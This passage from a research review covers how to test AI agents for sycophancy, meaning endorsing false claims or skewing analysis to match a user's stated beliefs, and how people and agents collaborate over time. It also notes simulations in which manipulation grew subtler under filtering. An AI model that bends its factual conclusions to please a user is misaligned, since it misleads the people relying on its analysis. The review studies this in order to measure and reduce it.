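To test whether an agent changes its factual answers to suit the user, a developer can ask it the same question under different user profiles. For the weather theory, the developer would give the agent the same sales figures each time. One profile would describe a user who has blamed the weather for months, another would describe a user who doubts that explanation, and a third version would have no profile. The developer would ignore differences in tone and record whether the agent says the figures support the theory. Each version needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same question.

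The test should include true claims as well as false ones. Suppose an agent endorses 30 of 200 false claims without a profile and 44 with one, an increase of 7 percentage points. A new version endorses only 10 of the false claims, but it also endorses only 120 of 200 true claims, compared with 180 for the old version. Most of its apparent improvement then comes from rejecting more claims, whether true or false.

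Other comparisons help to find the cause. Giving the agent someone else's profile shows whether the mere presence of a profile matters, and giving it a long conversation about an unrelated subject shows the effect of length. Checking single answers isn't enough to test an agent that works alone for an hour, because it could give in to the user's theory by leaving certain regions out of the analysis. The tester would have to examine the agent's actions as well as its conclusion.

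Several possible countermeasures already have measured effects, though most are by-products of experiments with another purpose:

- Moving the profile away from the question helps. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long scientific conversation between them, the increase in inappropriate agreement over the baseline fell from 7.0 points to 2.4. This is too clumsy for ordinary use, and it may also weaken the useful effects of the profile.
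- Using past conversations instead of a summary reduced the increase in sycophantic advice from 45 points to 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 33 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4, in Jain and colleagues' results. For Llama 4 Scout it made things worse.
- Training against agreeable qualities lowered inappropriate agreement by only about 1 point compared with a neutral rubric, in the experiment with the small Llama model.
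- Safety training and filtering by another model helped in some of Williams and colleagues' simulations but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. This would remove the increase in sycophancy caused by the profile, but not the sycophancy a model shows without one, which ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% across the 14 models they tested. That range is far wider than the effect of any countermeasure listed here, so the choice of model probably matters more than how the developer handles its memory.

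An agent could also work in two steps. It would first analyse the sales figures without access to the user's profile, and then use the profile to decide on the length, tone and order of the report. A separate check would compare the two versions to make sure the conclusion hadn't changed. This would take more computing, and it wouldn't suit questions whose answer depends on facts about the user, such as the one about tax.

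Users can reduce the pressure by how they phrase their questions. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. So "A colleague thinks the weather caused the fall. Do the figures support that?" is likely to get a more reliable answer than "I'm sure it was the weather."

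## Whether people and agents work better together over time

Wang and colleagues found in a study of 30 people that an agent that learns about its users can write better first drafts for them. This does not show whether the user and the agent achieve more together over months, because the user changes too, and not always for the better. Few researchers have followed the same partners for long enough to tell. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on AI that adjusts to people in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. In 23, the design covered a single encounter in which neither the person nor the AI adapted. Only the AI adapted in 8, only the person in 12, and both in 7. Of the 50 works, 11 looked beyond one episode of use.

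Moghaddam and Alipour chose these works to cover every mechanism of adaptation, so the counts are not a full count of the field's research. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, found a similar gap in 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. Most examined how teams divide roles and coordinate work, and few examined how they improve over the long term.

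### What a single session misses

A single session shows how well a user and an agent work together before they know each other. Suppose a fixed agent produces a sales report worth 80 points every month. An adaptive agent asks so many questions in the first month that the user loses patience, and its report is worth only 74, but its reports then improve by 3 points a month. The fixed agent would look better in a study of the first month, and the two would tie at 400 points in a study of five months. The adaptive agent's reports are better from the fourth month, but its total is higher only from the sixth.

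Harm can take just as long to appear. If someone lets an agent do all the analysis, any loss of their own skill will be gradual. Moghaddam and Alipour point out that mutual adaptation, loss of skill and growing sameness are all changes over time, so a study that measures only once can't detect them.

### Past experiments on working with AI

A demanding test of a partnership is whether a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Researchers call this gain human-AI synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

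The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. The table shows how the combinations compared with the better partner working alone.

| Experiments | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
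|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So there was no synergy on average. People scored much higher with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74), but letting the stronger partner work alone would have produced a better measured result.

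Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why it matters whether the person or the AI is stronger. In both, people saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

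When only one partner was right, pairs chose the right answer an estimated 60% of the time for hotel reviews, compared with 69% if they had always followed the AI. For birds, they chose correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if people had always kept their own answer. These estimates assume that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and that the pair is right whenever both partners are. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

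### How far these results apply to present agents

The newest of these experiments appeared in mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. This could make synergy rarer, because the losses occurred when the AI was the stronger partner, and that will be the case more often. A person who overrules a very accurate AI on a well-defined question will usually make the result worse.

But the experiments differ from work with an agent, which limits this conclusion. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person decided. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating content, which is much of what people now use agents for.

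Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that one partner can't do alone. An agent can't write a sales report that suits the user without hearing from the user, so there is no "AI alone" score to compare with. For tasks like this, it is more useful to compare different ways of involving the user.

People and AI can also combine their strengths without working together. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of over 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes that cancelled out. People in the earlier experiments may therefore have known things the AI didn't, and the negative average may show only that they had trouble using this knowledge once they had seen the AI's answer.

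Ju and Aral (2025) studied newer agents in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigning people to make advertisements with an AI agent or with another person. The pairs with an agent produced more advertisements, with better text but worse images. Making advertisements is closer to how people now work with agents than choosing between set options is, but the study did not measure what the agent could do alone, so it cannot show whether there was synergy.

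### Giving people the chance to learn

Most of the pooled experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. The typical study had one session with no practice and never told participants the right answers. The median number of trials was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions that included outcome feedback.

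Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback, and looked separately at studies in which the AI explained its answers.

| Conditions | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made a difference of 0.34 overall (interval −0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 in studies with explanations (0 to 0.94). The analysis found no sign that feedback mattered where the AI gave no explanations. This makes sense if an explanation is mainly useful to someone who can check it. Without the right answer, a plausible explanation just makes the AI more convincing. But a person who learns that the AI misidentified a bird can see that its explanation relied on the background, and will then distrust similar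 explanations.

The evidence is only suggestive. Every interval for conditions with feedback includes zero, and only 24 of the comparisons combined feedback with explanations. No study varied feedback alone, so the studies that gave it may differ from the others in other ways. The direction of the result did hold when Berger and colleagues accounted for 12 other features one at a time. They think the true effect may be larger, because most studies included early trials in their averages, before people had learned anything. In the three studies with detailed enough data, people followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

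Many users of agents are like the participants who received no feedback. The user with the sales report can see whether the report looks right, but may never find out whether its explanation for a fall in sales was correct. An agent could help by comparing its old forecasts with the real figures when they arrive and showing the user where it went wrong.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Berger and colleagues analyzed what people learn within a session. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed university students who worked with the same AI teammate, called Alex Ivy, in weekly sessions of about ten minutes over five weeks. They randomly assigned 50 students to 17 teams, and 48 of the students allowed the use of their data. Each team discussed a problem in a group chat, where Alex Ivy decided when to speak but took only about 30% of the turns.

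Nine teams had a version that challenged them, for example by asking a "what if" question when they agreed too quickly. Eight had a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out ideas the others had ignored. It wasn't allowed to propose solutions or judge ideas.

The students' reactions developed at three different speeds. They seemed to use more social words with the supportive agent from the first session, and the difference didn't grow. This is the weakest of the findings because its interval includes zero (*g* = 0.81, −0.18 to 1.81).

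Their ratings of the agent's helpfulness rose in sessions where it contributed more and fell in sessions where it contributed less. Their trust in AI before the course made no measurable difference. They rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session, by a wide margin (*g* = 1.57, interval 0.48 to 2.66), and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

Yet teams with the supportive agent rated their own collaboration increasingly highly. They began below the other teams on questions such as whether members built on each other's ideas, and finished above them (*g* = 1.30, interval 0.25 to 2.35). The positive words in their spoken reflections showed the same pattern. To test whether this could be due to chance, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the labels "challenging" and "supportive" among the teams 10,000 times. About 1.5% of the shuffles produced a pattern as strong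 as the real one.

If the study had lasted only one session, the supportive agent would have seemed worse in every way. But the study doesn't show that the agent caused the improvement. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the teams may instead have bonded over putting up with an unhelpful teammate. Their data fit this explanation, because the teams that rated the agent as less helpful improved more (a correlation of 0.64). With 17 teams, they couldn't separate the effect of this bonding from the effect of the agent's role.

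The study also had no group without an agent, so both kinds of team might have done as well or better on their own. The questions measured how the students felt about their collaboration, not how good their solutions were. The analysis covers only four sessions because a technical fault spoiled the third. Nixon and colleagues revised both versions of the agent after the first session.

Alex Ivy returned each week in the same role with no memory of individual students, so any adaptation came from the students. The study is good evidence that people's response to an agent can take weeks to emerge. It does not show what would happen if the agent also learned, or whether the teams would keep their gains after it left.

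### What the user's effort buys

Even in a long study, the quality of the final result is an incomplete measure of how well a person and an agent work together. A report that took the user three hours of corrections is a worse outcome than an equally good one that took ten minutes. *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "collaborative effort scaling", which plots the quality of the work against the user's effort.

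The simplest measure of the user's effort is the number of rounds in which the user does something. A finer measure also counts how much text the user has to read. Shen and colleagues define overall utility as the highest quality reached on each task, averaged over all tasks. The refinement gain is the average improvement over the first full draft.

| | First draft | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Refinement gain |
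|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Agent B | 70 | 79 | 86 | 90 | 20 |

Agent A scores higher on a test that grades only the first draft, and it is also the better choice for a user who has time for only one comment. But a user willing to comment twice gets a better report from Agent B.

When Shen and colleagues tried this with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip, current agents behaved more like Agent A. Extra effort from the user often led to little or no improvement over letting the agent work alone. The agents handled each request as it came but didn't develop an overall plan. Shen and colleagues also describe a real case in which a mathematician used AI models to help prove a theorem. The mathematician got one useful idea but later reflected that working alone would have been faster, because so many of the attempted proofs contained subtle errors.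 That was in 2025, and AI has since become far better at proofs.

Researchers can use the same curves to see whether a partnership improves over time by drawing a new one each month. An agent that has learned from the user should reach the same quality with less effort from the user. If Agent B's first draft is worth 80 next month and reaches 90 after one comment, the user has saved two rounds of work, but the refinement gain has fallen from 20 to 10. That drop alone would suggest that the partnership had got worse, so researchers need to look at the whole curve.

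They also have to decide what quality means before they see the results. *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* (2026) ran 4,980 simulated sessions and identified the point where more user effort stopped being worthwhile. But when it raised the weight of readability and scale in the quality score from 0.40 to 0.60, the share of simulated conditions in which collaboration did better doubled to 67%. The paper doesn't claim that collaboration helps real people, because a simulation can't establish that.

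### How experienced users work with agents

Companies that run agents can observe real people over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asked for permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

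Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping it during about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Small differences per turn add up, although the news site The Decoder took these figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. If an interruption is equally likely on every turn, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session is about 19% for new users and 31% for experienced users.

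Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). The agent adjusted too, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

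This pattern could mean that people and agents learn to work together, but there are other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Users may also have caused some of the change by gradually setting up the product to suit preferences they always had. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so the figures can't show how much the staff had learned.

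For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how much each user knew about the task, which is different from how well the user knew the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert.

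More knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and the others 5–7%. These figures compare sessions of similar type and value, but they come from a model's reading of the transcripts. A user whose session goes well may also look more expert as a result. If the figures are right, a user who stops learning about the subject will gradually get less out of the agent.

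People also use agents differently depending on what they already know. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer described working more collaboratively on unfamiliar code, letting the agent summarise it and handing over the job once they had agreed on a plan. The paper suggests that developers may have fundamentally different ideas of what collaborating with an agent means. So a user delegating more doesn't necessarily mean that the partnership has got better or worse.

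### Attention, skill and sameness

Trusting an agent more is sensible if it has earned the trust, but people can also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but in an experiment, 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Even so, the results suggest that people can still judge plans well long after they have stopped reading individual commands.

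Loss of skill is a slower problem. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Don't Outsource the Learning*, describes developers who paste an error message into an AI tool, accept the correction and move on: "The bug gets fixed but your mental model doesn't move." This is an opinion, but an experiment found something similar. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took without the chatbot.

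Another group had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than students who had never had AI, but about the same in the exam. So the harm came from how the tool helped, and a developer could largely avoid it.

Unlike those students, most people who use agents at work already have the skills they might lose. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

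Losing a skill matters only if the user will need it again, and few people regret being slower at long division. The user with the sales report may never have to draw a chart by hand, but someone has to notice when the agent's figures are wrong, and that takes much of the knowledge needed to produce them. Anthropic (2026) summarised outside research which found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of Claude conversations but varied in how much they understood and learned from the results, so directing the work does not guarantee that people stay good at it.

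AI can also make people's work more alike. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some of them with ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories also resembled each other more. Each person took part in only one session, so the study couldn't measure change over time. Moghaddam and Alipour cite research suggesting that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the unique knowledge that made a person a useful partner.

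Personalization might make users less similar to each other, since each would have an agent with different habits. It could also narrow what each user gets, as happened with the memory systems that kept suggesting Pat Metheny.

### An experiment that could isolate adaptation

None of the studies so far shows what an agent's adaptation contributes to joint work over time. The closest is *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which compared two versions of an agent that carries out tasks on websites, identical except that one had a module for predicting when the user would want to step in. In preliminary results, users rated that version 36.8% higher on average, on questions such as whether it matched their preferences and whether they felt in control. But they had already used the ordinary version when they rated it, so some of the improvement may come from practice, and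 the ratings didn't measure the quality of the work.

A stronger experiment would randomly assign each user one of two agents that start out identical. The adaptive agent keeps what it learns from one session to the next, while the frozen agent starts afresh every time. Users can learn in both groups, so a lasting difference between the groups would come from the agent's adaptation and how people respond to it. A third group could use an agent with notes about somebody else, to check whether any benefit comes from knowing the user it is working with.

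The pairs would need to work together for many sessions, perhaps weekly for six months. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend comparing the pair's performance in each session with that of the better partner working alone, and tracking whether people rely on the AI when they should. The researchers would also record the user's effort and have judges grade the work without knowing which agent helped produce it. Everyone would have to keep the same underlying model throughout, because an update could disrupt what the users had learned. The model would therefore be out of date by the end of the study.

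The final session is the most informative. Each user would do comparable tasks with their usual agent, with a new agent that knows nothing about them, and with no agent. Suppose everyone scored 65 alone at the start, and the final scores were as follows.

| Final test | Users of the adaptive agent | Users of the frozen agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the usual agent | 88 | 80 |
| With a new agent | 76 | 80 |
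| With no agent | 60 | 66 |

For the frozen group, the new agent is no different from the usual one. In this example, adaptation has raised joint performance by 8 points, and most studies would report only that result. But users of the adaptive agent do 4 points worse than the frozen group when they switch to a new agent, perhaps because they no longer explain what they want. They have also become 5 points worse at working alone, while the frozen group has improved slightly. Whether the adaptive agent is worth having depends on how likely the user is to lose it. If the only alternative is working alone, its users score 8 points higher than the frozen group when they have their agent and 6 points lower when they don't, so they do better on average if it is available more than about 43% of the time.

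The researchers could also pair an adapted agent with a new user. If it still did better than a frozen agent, it would have learned something about the task in general, which the developer could build into the agent for everyone. If it did worse, what it learned would be specific to the first user.

The main obstacle is sample size. With one score per person, researchers need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between them. Measuring each person repeatedly reduces that number, but it would still be far more than the 17 teams in Nixon and colleagues' study or the five people per method in Wang and colleagues'. The developers of popular agents could recruit enough users in a day and already have the software to switch memory on and off, but they would still have to persuade some users to work without an agent at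 the end of the study.
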